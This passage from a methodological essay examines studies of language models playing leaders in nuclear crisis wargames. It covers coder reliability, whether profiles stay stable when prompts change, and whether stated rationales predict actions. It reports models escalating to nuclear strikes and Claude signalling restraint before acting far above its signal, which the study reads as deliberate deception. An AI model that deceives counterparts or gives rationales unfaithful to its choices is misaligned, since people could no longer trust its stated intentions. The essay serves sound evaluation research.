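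Google's Gemini coded 73.0 per cent of the rationales as modelling the opponent, and Anthropic's model coded 85.5 per cent that way. They agreed on 86.6 per cent of the texts, but two coders who say yes that often would agree on about 66 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.60, compared with 0.75 for whether the rationale considered how long the game would last.

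Payne and Alloui-Cros found that the coders disagreed because they used different thresholds. Gemini required an explicit theory about the opponent, such as "they seem to be playing Tit-for-Tat". Anthropic's model accepted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's moves, such as "since they cooperated, I will". The published percentages imply that in about 97 per cent of the disagreements, Anthropic's model coded yes and Gemini coded no.

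The main analysis uses only the texts on which the coders agreed. This changes the question the analysis answers, because it keeps rationales that name a type of opponent and those that ignore the opponent but drops most of those in between. A written rule with examples of borderline cases would have been better. The same problem would arise in LTA if one coder recorded distrust only for open suspicion and another also recorded it for wariness.

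The paper also includes an informal profile of the players by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which called Google's agent a "calculating game theorist" and compared it to Henry Kissinger. It compared OpenAI's agent to Woodrow Wilson. The descriptions fit the way the agents played. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did not use a codebook, and it is unclear from the result whether its description of Google's agent was affected by both being Gemini models.

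A safer study would use model coders from developers whose models didn't play, and hide the players' names from the coders. If that is impractical, every coder should score every player's text, so that the analyst can check whether coders score models from their own developer differently. Two model coders may also make the same mistake, which only a comparison with human coding can reveal.

Fixed rules still have an advantage because the existing norm-group scores come from rule-based software. An analyst who codes with a language model also has to recode the speeches of any human leaders used for comparison.

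### A design for a first study

Payne's published data would be enough for a first attempt.

1. Separate the texts. The analyst scores public statements and private rationales separately, and leaves out the forecasts and self-assessments. PsyCL's minimum is 4,000 words per profile. If a public statement averages 50 words, that takes 80 turns, so each model would have enough public text for two or three profiles but not for one per game.
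2. Mask the prompt. The analyst replaces the names of the two states with markers for self and other, replaces the menu's wording with a neutral marker, and removes other phrases copied from the briefs and scenarios. Both the original and the masked versions get scores.
3. Write the codebook and try it out. Two trained people code a small random sample, compare their answers and revise the rules. They then look at sentences on which several model coders disagree, because Nakamura and colleagues found that these are often the ones that divide people.
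4. Code a fresh sample by hand. With 400 sentences per model, an accuracy of 85 per cent would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The sample must include sentences in which the software found no verb to code, or the missing actors in passive sentences will never show up as errors.
5. Run the full coding with Profiler Plus and with at least two language models from developers outside the tournament.
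6. Score the baselines. These are the prompt alone, each model's account of the same crisis as a historian, and a simple count of hostile words. Human players should be added if anyone can recruit them.

Researchers have to report the software's accuracy separately for each AI leader. If the two leaders threaten equally often but the software misses a tenth of Claude's threats and a third of GPT-5.2's, GPT-5.2 will look more peaceful.

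Some sentences will remain ambiguous, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result under each reading. The invented president from the border crisis had 9 cooperative and 21 hostile verbs for others, which gave a P-1 of −0.40. If four of the hostile codes were doubtful, P-1 could range from −0.40 to −0.13. Even the top of that wide range is far below the mainstream average of 0.48, so the doubtful verbs wouldn't change the conclusion.

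The simple word count tests whether the elaborate scheme is needed. If counting words such as "attack" and "threaten" separates the models as well as P-1 and I-1 do, the scores are measuring hostile vocabulary, and calling them beliefs adds nothing. The differences between models also have to be larger than the differences between coders reading the same text, and they have to remain after the masking.

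## Whether a profile stays the same when the prompt changes

An AI leader's scores could reflect the model that wrote the text, the character in the leader brief, or the situation in the scenario. An analyst can find out which by changing one at a time and checking whether the scores change.

| If the scores describe | New model, same brief and crisis | New brief, same model and crisis | New crisis, same model and brief |
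| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Scores change | No change | No change |
| The character | No change | Scores change | No change |
| The situation | No change | No change | Scores change |

Real scores probably mix all three. Models can also react differently to the same change. For example, a deadline might make one model more hostile and have no effect on another. An average over all crises would then misdescribe the first model, and the analyst would need separate scores for crises with and without deadlines.

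Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, or running it again, shouldn't affect the scores under any of these readings, so any difference is noise.

Most of the evidence is about what models do in a crisis. It bears on profiles only indirectly, because a model's words could change more or less than its actions when the prompt changes.

### Payne's three personalities

Payne labeled each model in the tournament. Claude is "A Calculating Hawk" because it steadily escalated to threatening strategic nuclear strikes but never chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 is "Jekyll and Hyde" because it was restrained in some games and ruthless in others. Gemini is "The Madman" because it swung between de-escalation and extreme aggression, and was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war.

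Some evidence suggests that these profiles are traits of the models. In the scenario about alliance credibility, a game between Claude and Gemini reached 850 on the escalation ladder and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the same scenario, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns. Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, Claude in 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 in none. The word "unpredictable" comes from Premier Beta's brief, but GPT-5.2 played Beta too, so the brief can't fully explain the difference.

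Payne also sees parallels with the earlier prisoner's dilemma study, in which Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's models were cooperative and Anthropic's was flexible. But labels this loose are easy to match, and "cooperative" describes only one side of the OpenAI model labelled "Jekyll and Hyde" in the newer study. A trait that did appear in two such different games, and in two generations of models, would be impressive.

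GPT-5.2's label covers two profiles. The median of the highest rungs it reached in each game was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Claude's median was around 850 in both. On this measure, Claude's behaviour is consistent with a profile that belongs to the model, while GPT-5.2's behaviour depends heavily on the situation.

The medians for GPT-5.2 come from only six open-ended peaks and eight deadline peaks, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The published ranges imply that the deadline peaks were 450, 725, 725, 850, 950, 950, 1,000 and 1,000. Accidents produced both 1,000s, after the model had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other. Using those choices instead lowers the deadline median from 900 to about 790, still far above the open-ended median of 175.

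We can be less sure that the deadline caused the change, because Payne did not run the same crisis with and without one. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. The deadline games included a scenario in which, according to the prompt, failure to strike first means "certain destruction", and another in which the enemy is trying to overthrow the government. A model that reacted only to those threats would have produced much the same pattern.

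The race for minerals is the best evidence that deadlines matter in themselves, since its prompt doesn't mention nuclear weapons or national survival. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 and 725 in that scenario, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. But the minerals prompt also has a rule that whoever holds more territory at turn 15 wins everything, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline.

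Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario, but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to time pressure. The published data may allow a better test. Two footnotes describe an apparently open-ended minerals game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and one quotes turn 40, which a game with a 15-turn deadline would never reach. If that game exists, comparing it with the deadline version would be the closest thing in the tournament to a controlled experiment.

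Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 reacts to losing. Payne reported in 2025 that language models follow prospect theory, which says that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A player who is behind faces a certain loss with one turn left, but can still hope to recover when there is no deadline. A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving GPT-5.2 a comfortable lead just before a deadline. If the deadline itself drives the escalation, the model should still escalate.

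### Giving the model a different character

Payne argues that the roles mattered less than the models, because each model kept its own style on both sides. The argument is reasonable, but the design makes it hard to isolate the effect of character. The cautious president always led State Alpha, which was always the aggressor. The cautious brief and the aggressive assignment could cancel each other out and make the two roles look alike. The two briefs are also fairly similar, since both describe leaders who worry about looking weak. An analyst could measure any remaining role effect by scoring each model separately as Alpha and as Beta.

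In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues tried much more extreme characters. They ran a wargame about a confrontation between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan with 107 national security experts, then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams of players in the same game. The prompt described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist in one experiment and as an aggressive sociopath in another. They found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of team for either model, in either of the game's two moves.

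Such a large difference in the brief should have had some effect, so this result is strong evidence that those two models largely ignored it. But it may be weak evidence of how a model would act as a single leader. One model wrote the lines for all six members of a team, and Lamparth and colleagues describe the discussions as a "farcical harmony" in which players rarely disagreed. A model that can't write an argument between six people may still be able to play one pacifist. The researchers say it is unclear whether asking models to play individuals would work better.

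When Lamparth and colleagues had the models write more dialogue before deciding, the teams chose more aggressive actions. The length of the dialogue should have been irrelevant, but it changed the decisions more clearly than the players' characters did.

Newer models quote their briefs, so the briefs certainly affect what they write. But a model could call itself cunning in every rationale and still make the same moves it would have made as a cautious president. Its LTA scores would then describe the assigned character, not the model's own tendencies that drive its actions. The pacifist and sociopath experiment would be worth repeating with current models playing single leaders, scoring what they write separately from what they do.

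### Advising a different country

The country in the prompt is another kind of role, and newer models do respond to it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for NDM Bench, the test of nuclear policy from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered multiple-choice questions about what a state should do. The prompt cast them as advisers, not leaders, so the results apply to AI leaders only by analogy.

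Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. They left the countries unnamed so that the same crisis could happen to any of nine nuclear-armed states. The main measure is the nuclear-option rate, the share of answers that recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons.

Across all the models, the rate averaged 31 per cent when the prompt named North Korea as the state to advise, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. The models differed from each other by a similar amount, from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model.

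Both the model and the role affected how often agents chose nuclear options. Seven of the eight models chose them most often for North Korea, as expected if the role influences the choice. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea. GLM had the highest rate of any model for eight of the nine countries, so its top rank hardly depended on the role.

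*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the same partnership, had tested seven earlier models on broader foreign policy questions. Those models' recommendations also depended on which country they were advising, so the effect isn't limited to nuclear questions.

However, countries also differ in their arsenals, doctrines and histories, so good advice for North Korea could be bad advice for the United States. Jensen and colleagues read a sample of answers closely and found that a quarter of those about China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. They therefore don't call the differences between countries a bias. For the same reason, the result doesn't show how a model would respond to two different presidents of the same country.

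### Changing the crisis

The AI players in League and Dawson's games didn't use nuclear weapons until one side had an explicit objective. In the first game, a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, yet the players didn't even hold demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

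Based on this evidence, League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They are responding to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who attributed escalation to training text full of coercive strategy. The sequence of games fits League and Dawson's hypothesis, though there were only a few runs. Both explanations could also be true, since training could give a model many coercive moves that it uses only when it has something to win.

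Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, whereas no model in NDM Bench recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. Part of this gap arises because a game offers many chances to use a weapon. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from the rules, the scenarios, the models, or the way one strike leads to another.

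Jensen and colleagues also tested how much alarming language changes the models' answers. They asked each escalation question in a plain version and in versions with two added sentences, one calling the situation a threat to national survival and one mentioning a nuclear strike as an option. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, the nuclear-option rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

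The small effect on GPT-5.2 is some evidence that frightening words alone did not cause its transformation in Payne's deadline games. This evidence is far from conclusive because answering one question is very different from losing territory for 18 turns.

A model's restraint can also be limited to one kind of decision, so its answers about crises can wrongly suggest that it will favor cooperation elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons and was among the least forceful models in a crisis. But when asked whether to join an arms control agreement, it advised against cooperating more often than five of the other seven models.

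### The Greenland study

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, tried to get behind actions to the preferences that produce them. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an institution or making a military threat. The researchers assumed that a model values an action according to this formula:

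*u* = *αG* + *βκH* − *γ*|*G* − *H*| − *δN* − *ηL*

*G* is the player's own gain and *H* is the other side's. *κ* is +1 if the other side's last move was cooperative, −1 if it was hostile and 0 if it was neutral. *N* marks actions that break a norm, and *L* marks actions that break a promise. The other five Greek letters are weights for the preferences to be estimated: self-interest, reciprocity, dislike of inequality, respect for norms and consistency. The researchers turned the values into probabilities with the same kind of formula that language models use to choose tokens, then looked for the weights that made the observed choices most likely.

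The weight on norms was 4.64 for Claude Opus 4.7, 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and −1.17 for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. Kimi's negative weight means that, other things being equal, it favoured actions that broke norms. Adl and Williams trust the signs and rankings of the weights more than their sizes, because their method got the sizes substantially wrong when they tested it on simulated data. The published weights also pool all six roles, so Kimi's weights reflect its choices as both the United States and Greenland.

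If the weights are real preferences, they should stay the same when the prompt changes. Adl and Williams ran one version of the game with a neutral prompt and another that presented American coercion as a real possibility. The share of aggressive actions rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. The next table gives each model's score on an index that combines lying, escalation and breaking norms.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Coercion prompt | Change |
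| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.065 | 0.248 | +0.183 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.073 | 0.233 | +0.160 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.053 | 0.206 | +0.153 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.073 | 0.207 | +0.134 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.089 | 0.213 | +0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.082 | 0.162 | +0.080 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.066 | 0.135 | +0.070 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.061 | 0.077 | +0.015 |

All eight models became more aggressive, which fits the situation reading. But their order also changed. Kimi had the third-lowest score with the neutral prompt and the highest with the coercion prompt. The correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of the reshuffling may be chance, since the neutral scores are so close together. Even so, profiling these models in a calm version of the crisis would have revealed little about which would be most aggressive in a tense one.

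The study has a serious data problem. Adl and Williams labelled 317 of their 2,572 English-language games as mock runs, in which a stand-in program produced the output instead of a model. They base their main conclusions on 77,137 decisions. At 30 decisions per game, 2,572 games give 77,160 decisions. Subtracting the 23 decisions they excluded for other reasons leaves exactly 77,137, so the main sample seems to include the mock games, which make up about one in eight. The analysis needs repeating without them before anyone relies on the figures for particular models.

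Researchers could test stability better by estimating each model's weights from the neutral games and using them to predict its choices in the coercion games. If the predictions failed, the weights would describe only how the model behaves in one situation, and calling them preferences would be misleading.

### Asking the same question again

Some answers vary even when the role and situation stay the same. Jensen and colleagues asked every model each question five times, shuffling the order of the answer options each time. On escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

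| Model | Same answer all five times | Mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

This inconsistency can be mistaken for a personality. DeepSeek had one of the highest nuclear-option rates, but 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. Calling it a hawk would suggest a settled preference that it doesn't have. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

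Free-form answers have the same problem. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Jensen and colleagues summarise, found that rewording the prompt for a crisis simulation, or rerunning the same prompt, changes what models decide. Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Studies that gave models opinion surveys found that the models' answers changed with the wording and format of the questions, and became closer to random when the researchers shuffled the options. Personality questionnaires have a similar format, so a model's scores on them may change just as easily.

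### How to measure stability

A single answer can be unreliable even when the average of many answers is not. To find out how many texts a profile needs, an analyst can divide the variation in scores into parts. Suppose several models each write about the same crises, with the same set of differently worded instructions, and the analyst calculates an I-1 score for every text. In this invented case, the variances are:

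- 0.010 between models, which is the part a profile is meant to capture;
- 0.015 from models reacting differently to different scenarios;
- 0.005 from models reacting differently to different wordings;
- 0.010 left over, mostly from the randomness of each run.

Reliability is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from lasting differences between models. With one text per model, it is 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.015 + 0.005 + 0.010) = 0.25. So if the analyst scored the models on one crisis and then on another crisis with different wording, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.25.

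Averaging over more texts shrinks the unwanted parts. With *s* scenarios and *w* wordings of each, the formula is:

reliability = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.015/*s* + 0.005/*w* + 0.010/*sw*)

With ten scenarios and five wordings, the denominator is 0.010 + 0.0015 + 0.001 + 0.0002 = 0.0127, so reliability is about 0.79. This design requires 50 texts per model, but a different selection of the same number can be much less useful.

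| Texts from each model | Reliability |
| --- | --- |
| 1 text | 0.25 |
| 50 runs of the same prompt | 0.33 |
| 50 wordings of one scenario | 0.40 |
| 50 scenarios in one wording | 0.65 |
| 10 scenarios in 5 wordings each | 0.79 |

Repeating one prompt hardly helps, because it averages out only the randomness between runs. Even unlimited rewordings of a single crisis would leave reliability at 0.40. The analyst would have a very precise profile of each model's behavior in that crisis, but might easily mistake it for the model's general profile.

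We can estimate the likely error in a model's score from the same figures. The standard deviation between models is the square root of 0.010, or 0.10. The error in a score from one text has a standard deviation of 0.17, which is larger than the typical difference between models. With the ten-by-five design, the error's standard deviation is 0.05, so two such profiles of the same model would usually agree to within 0.1, about as closely as profiles of Trump do.

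These calculations apply to comparisons between models that face the same prompts. If a scenario makes every model sound more hostile, the ranking doesn't change, so the formula leaves that effect out. This shared effect matters a great deal when the analyst compares a model with human leaders. If it has a variance of 0.040, it adds 0.004 to the denominator with ten scenarios, and reliability falls from 0.79 to 0.60. With one text, reliability falls from 0.25 to about 0.13.

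An analyst can estimate the variances by having every model write several texts for every combination of scenario and wording. Adding two or more leader briefs would also let the analyst measure the effect of character. Payne's tournament doesn't have this structure. Claude played eight of its 14 sides in open-ended games and Gemini only four, so each model's overall average would partly reflect which crises it was given.

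Three models are also too few to estimate how much models differ. If three models' true averages had a variance of 0.010, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the variance among models in general would run from about 0.003 to 0.4. With eight models, it would run from 0.004 to 0.04, which is still wide but narrow enough to be useful.

### When a score ought to change

A defender of these profiles could object that human leaders' words also change with circumstances. Carter's scores changed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Trump sounded far less complex when he talked about Islamic State, but nobody concluded that either of them had no beliefs. A measure that gave GPT-5.2 the same score whether its ally was safe or under attack would probably be picking up the model's usual writing style.

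The objection is valid when the prompt changes in ways that would matter to a sensible leader, such as adding an invasion, a new rival or a deadline, but not when the options are shuffled or the same prompt is run again. Jensen and colleagues make the same distinction, attributing a tendency to a model only if it persists under changes that shouldn't affect the answer.

Models may not be noisier than people. Researchers can measure a model's inconsistency by running it repeatedly, but they cannot put Carter back in December 1979 five times to see whether he always responds the same way. Part of what looks like conviction in a human leader may be chance.

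A profile can also describe how a model's behavior changes with the prompt. "Restrained, unless it is losing and time is running out" is a valid description of a leader, and it may be true of GPT-5.2. But Payne chose the Jekyll and Hyde label after seeing the games, so the same games can't confirm it. A proper test would use new crises, each run with and without a deadline, and the analyst would predict beforehand which versions would make the model escalate. If GPT-5.2 escalated just as often without the deadline, the description would be wrong.

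## Whether stated rationales predict the actions chosen

Someone who has seen only the state of the game can often guess an AI leader's next move, so a correct guess made after reading the leader's reflections on the crisis doesn't show that the reflections helped. To find out what the text contributes, an analyst makes two forecasts of the same choice. The first uses the scenario, the moves so far and the identity of the model. The second also uses what the model wrote before choosing. The text adds predictive value only if the second forecast is better.

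Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this kind of comparison on 18 models. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then guessed what it would say about a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanations raised the accuracy of these guesses by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Since a forecaster who is already accurate has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

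normalised gain = (accuracy with text − accuracy without text) / (1 − accuracy without text)

By this measure, the explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanation contains information that other models can't work out from the case.

This is encouraging for profilers, but the questions had only two possible answers and came from health, business and ethics, not from wars with a history of earlier moves. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every forecaster. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

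No published study appears to have made the same comparison for AI leaders.

### A score that correlates with actions but adds nothing

Suppose an analyst uses P-1 scores to label each reflection from 200 turns of an invented crisis game as hostile or mild. Half of the turns come from games with a deadline.

| Type of game | Reflection | Turns | Nuclear moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | Hostile | 80 | 56 |
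| Deadline | Mild | 20 | 14 |
| No deadline | Hostile | 20 | 2 |
| No deadline | Mild | 80 | 8 |

Nuclear moves follow 58 of the 100 hostile reflections and 22 of the 100 mild ones, a correlation of 0.37. Predicting a nuclear move after every hostile reflection and restraint after every mild one would be right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for always predicting restraint. This looks like evidence that beliefs guide action.

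But in deadline games the model goes nuclear 70 per cent of the time whether its reflection is hostile or mild, and in the other games it does so 10 per cent of the time either way. A forecaster who knows only whether a game has a deadline is right 80 per cent of the time, and adding the P-1 score doesn't change that. The deadline makes the model both write and act more harshly.

The score would improve predictions if it distinguished between turns within the same type of game. If 68 of the 70 nuclear moves in deadline games followed hostile reflections, for example, accuracy would rise from 80 to 88 per cent, a normalised gain of 40 per cent.

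Accuracy can miss smaller improvements because it counts only the forecaster's top guess. If the text raises the forecast probability of a strike from 60 to 90 per cent and the strike happens, the top guess is right both times and accuracy doesn't change. A log score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, falls from 0.51 to 0.11, and a lower score is better. The log score also suits Payne's 30-option menu, where a forecaster will rarely name the exact option.

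### Reasons and behaviour that move together

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a real experiment that resembles the invented example. Four models played 320 short games in which each player could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Some games added a third player, a known end after ten periods, or a channel for public messages. Chupilkin sorted the models' private reasoning by recurring phrases.

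| Version of the game | Games ending in war | Reasoning backwards from the last period | Striking first as a precaution | Trust and signalling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 65% | 1.2% | 27.9% | 5.1% |
| Third player | 81.3% | 1.8% | 34.4% | |
| Known end | 100% | 27.3% | | |
| Public messages | 42.5% | | | 14.0% |

The last three columns give shares of all reasoning entries, where Chupilkin reports them. Stated reasons and behaviour clearly shifted together, in the directions that theories of conflict suggest. But the changes to the game could have caused both shifts, so the pattern doesn't show that the reasoning helps predict what a model will do.

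The outcomes of these games are also easy to predict without reading the reasoning. Claude Sonnet never started a war in the basic version, while GPT-5 games ended in war 95 per cent of the time. Based on the published rates, a forecaster who knew only the model and the game version would predict 287 of the 320 outcomes (90 per cent) correctly. Reading the reasoning could raise that accuracy by about ten percentage points at most. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) likewise cautions that a gain near zero may only mean the forecaster was already accurate.

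The amount of text also depended on the outcome. A peaceful game lasted ten periods and produced 20 entries, while a war in the first period produced two. About 84 per cent of the entries in the basic version must therefore come from the 28 games that stayed peaceful, so the shift in wars explains part of the shift in reasons.

Chupilkin's data allow a better test. In 28 of the games with a known end, one player attacked and the other did not. Both players were the same model with the same rules, so any difference between the attacker's reasoning and its opponent's would add information that the baseline lacks. But the test requires the reasoning to come before the choice. Chupilkin says it does, but the prompt lists the action first and the reasoning last.

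### When the rationale gives away the answer

When a model names its chosen option in its rationale, predicting its action is trivial. If it writes "I will therefore carry out a Nuclear Demonstration", a forecaster can predict a nuclear demonstration without a theory of the model's beliefs.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, measured how badly this distorts the results. On yes-or-no questions, they compared useful facts written by people with a sentence that only stated the answer, such as "The answer is True". On a log score like the one above, the useful facts improved the forecast by 0.121 and the bare answer improved it by 0.673, so an analyst using that measure would rate the bare answer as by far the better explanation.

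Deleting the giveaway words seems an obvious repair, but Jiang and colleagues argue that it doesn't work for free text, where the answer and the reasons are hard to separate. Their method has three steps:

1. A small model learns to guess the answer from the rationale alone. The words it relies on are the likely giveaways.
2. A second model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, leaving most of the rationale as it was.
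3. The forecaster trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on words that point to different answers in different versions.

After this correction, the useful facts scored 0.115 and the bare answer scored 0.038. An earlier method, *REV* (2022), scores a rationale only on what it adds to an empty restatement of the question and answer. Jiang and colleagues object that when the restatement already contains the answer, even a genuine reason adds almost nothing.

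Text that reveals an AI leader's chosen action includes the names and descriptions of the menu options and phrases such as "we will hold back this turn". Payne's three steps help separate reasoning from choice, because the models finish their reflection before the decision step begins. The analyst should leave out the private rationale, which appears in the same output as the action. The reflection still needs masking, since a model may announce its plan early.

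The forecast step is a harder case because it names an option, but as a prediction of the rival's move. On turn 19 of the Regime Survival game, GPT-5.2 wrote of the need to match the rival's "likely expanded nuclear move" and then chose the Expanded Nuclear Campaign. If a model tends to match the move it forecasts, the forecast is a legitimate and perhaps strong predictor of its action, but the analyst should report the forecast's contribution separately from the belief scores'.

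Another solution is to use the rationale to predict the model's action in a different case. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes the difference between predicting an answer from its accompanying explanation and predicting the answer to an altered question. An analyst could read a model's reasoning from turn 9 and predict what it will do when researchers rerun that turn with a deadline added. Reasoning that names the original move would then not be enough to make the prediction.

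The analyst must also test the forecaster on games it wasn't trained on. If it trains on turns 8 and 10 of a game and then predicts turn 9, it can use a phrase such as "coup dynamics" to match the turn to that game and draw on how the fighting went in the other turns. Holding back whole games prevents this. To claim that a belief score works in crises generally, the analyst has to hold back whole scenarios too.

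### Signals and actions in Payne's tournament

Payne compared each model's announced intention with the action it took on the same turn, and counted the two as a match if they were within 50 points of each other on the escalation ladder.

| Model | Matched | Action well above signal | Action well below signal | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | +27 |
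| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | −8 |
| Gemini | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | +14 |

How often Claude did what it signalled depended on how far it escalated. Below 200 on the escalation ladder, 84 per cent of its actions matched its signals. From 200 to 500, 70 per cent went further than it had signalled, and above 500, 60 per cent did. Payne interprets this as a cunning strategy of earning trust when the stakes were low and breaking it when they were high.

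Some of that pattern comes from the way Payne measured it. The low rungs are close together, so a leader who announces comprehensive sanctions (30) and orders a ground advance (70) still counts as keeping its word under the 50-point rule. Payne also grouped turns by action. Even if Claude had picked its signals and actions at random, its most extreme actions would usually have exceeded their signals, because there is little room above them on the scale. Grouping the turns by signal would be fairer, and closer to the position of a rival who has to decide what to expect after a given announcement.

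Accidents may also add to the gaps between signals and actions. Payne lists a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000 for GPT-5.2 on turn 19 of the Regime Survival game, but the model had chosen 725 before an accident raised its action to 1,000.

A false signal is meant to deceive a rival, while an unfaithful rationale is a wrong account of what produced the choice. An agent can send a false signal and still give a faithful rationale if it announces restraint, writes privately that it is bluffing, and then attacks for the reasons it gave privately. It can also keep every promise while giving reasons that had nothing to do with its choices.

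In this game, the rival sees a signal only on the next turn, together with the action it accompanied. A false signal therefore can't mislead the rival about that action, though it can affect what the rival expects later.

Payne presents one of Claude's statements as an open acknowledgement of its strategy. After signalling 175 and choosing 850, Claude wrote that it was "escalating significantly above my predicted opponent action" because its position was catastrophic. Here Claude compares its action with its forecast of the opponent's action, as the prompt requires, and doesn't mention its signal. Claude may well have intended to deceive, but this quotation is weak evidence of it.

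False signals can still be useful to a forecaster. Claude's action fell well below its signal only about one time in ten, so the signal works as a rough minimum. When Gemini's actions differed from its signals, they were higher about as often as they were lower, so its signals are probably less useful for predicting what it will do.

GPT-5.2 made 241 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", compared with Claude's 34. Payne found that rivals backed down after about 27 per cent of such threats across the tournament. For a profile, it would be more useful to know how often a model carried out its threat when the rival did not back down.

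### Private doubts and controlled strikes

Private text avoids the problem of bluffing, but it can still mislead a forecaster. On turn 6 of a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and that its intellectual approach might make it overconfident. It then chose a Strategic Nuclear Threat, which meant targeting major cities and demanding surrender.

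A reader who took the doubt as a sign of caution would have predicted the wrong move. The doubt might instead predict escalation, if Claude tends to mention risks just before taking them. Counting how often similar admissions precede large and small moves would show whether it does. Payne's prompt requires self-assessment every turn, so there should be plenty of admissions to count.

GPT-5.2's turn-19 rationale described the planned nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". This description fit the campaign the model had chosen reasonably well, although it is alarming to call such a campaign controlled. The accident rule, not the model, caused the all-out nuclear war that followed, so the war does not make the description absurd or dishonest.

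The stated rationale fits the action partly because GPT-5.2 copied the menu's wording. It wrote of "multiple tactical strikes", and the menu describes the option as "Multiple tactical strikes; threaten strategic". A forecaster could identify the move from that phrase alone. The model itself added the point about avoiding population centres, and it would be more interesting to test whether that predicts which targets it chooses in other games.

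The models' assessments of their own abilities also have a mixed record. GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms", and it did keep underestimating its rivals, by 43 ladder points on average. Its forecasts missed by 97 points on average, Claude's by 85 and Gemini's by 149. Payne calls GPT-5.2's self-appraisals accurate, but supports this with quotations. Testing the claim properly would mean checking whether the model's forecasts were worse on the turns when it rated itself lower.

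GPT-5.2 also recognised that it was losing, both in games with a deadline and in games without one. Its average action was 78 without a deadline, just below a full conventional assault, and 200 with one, well into nuclear threats. Someone who didn't know about the deadline therefore could not have predicted its next move well from its statements that it was losing.

### When every model sounds cooperative

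In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova and colleagues gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that American graduate students had used in four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each country or organisation chose one economic, one security and one diplomatic action per round. All the simulations except the wildfire had a second round. The table shows how often each model picked the same action as the students.

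| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
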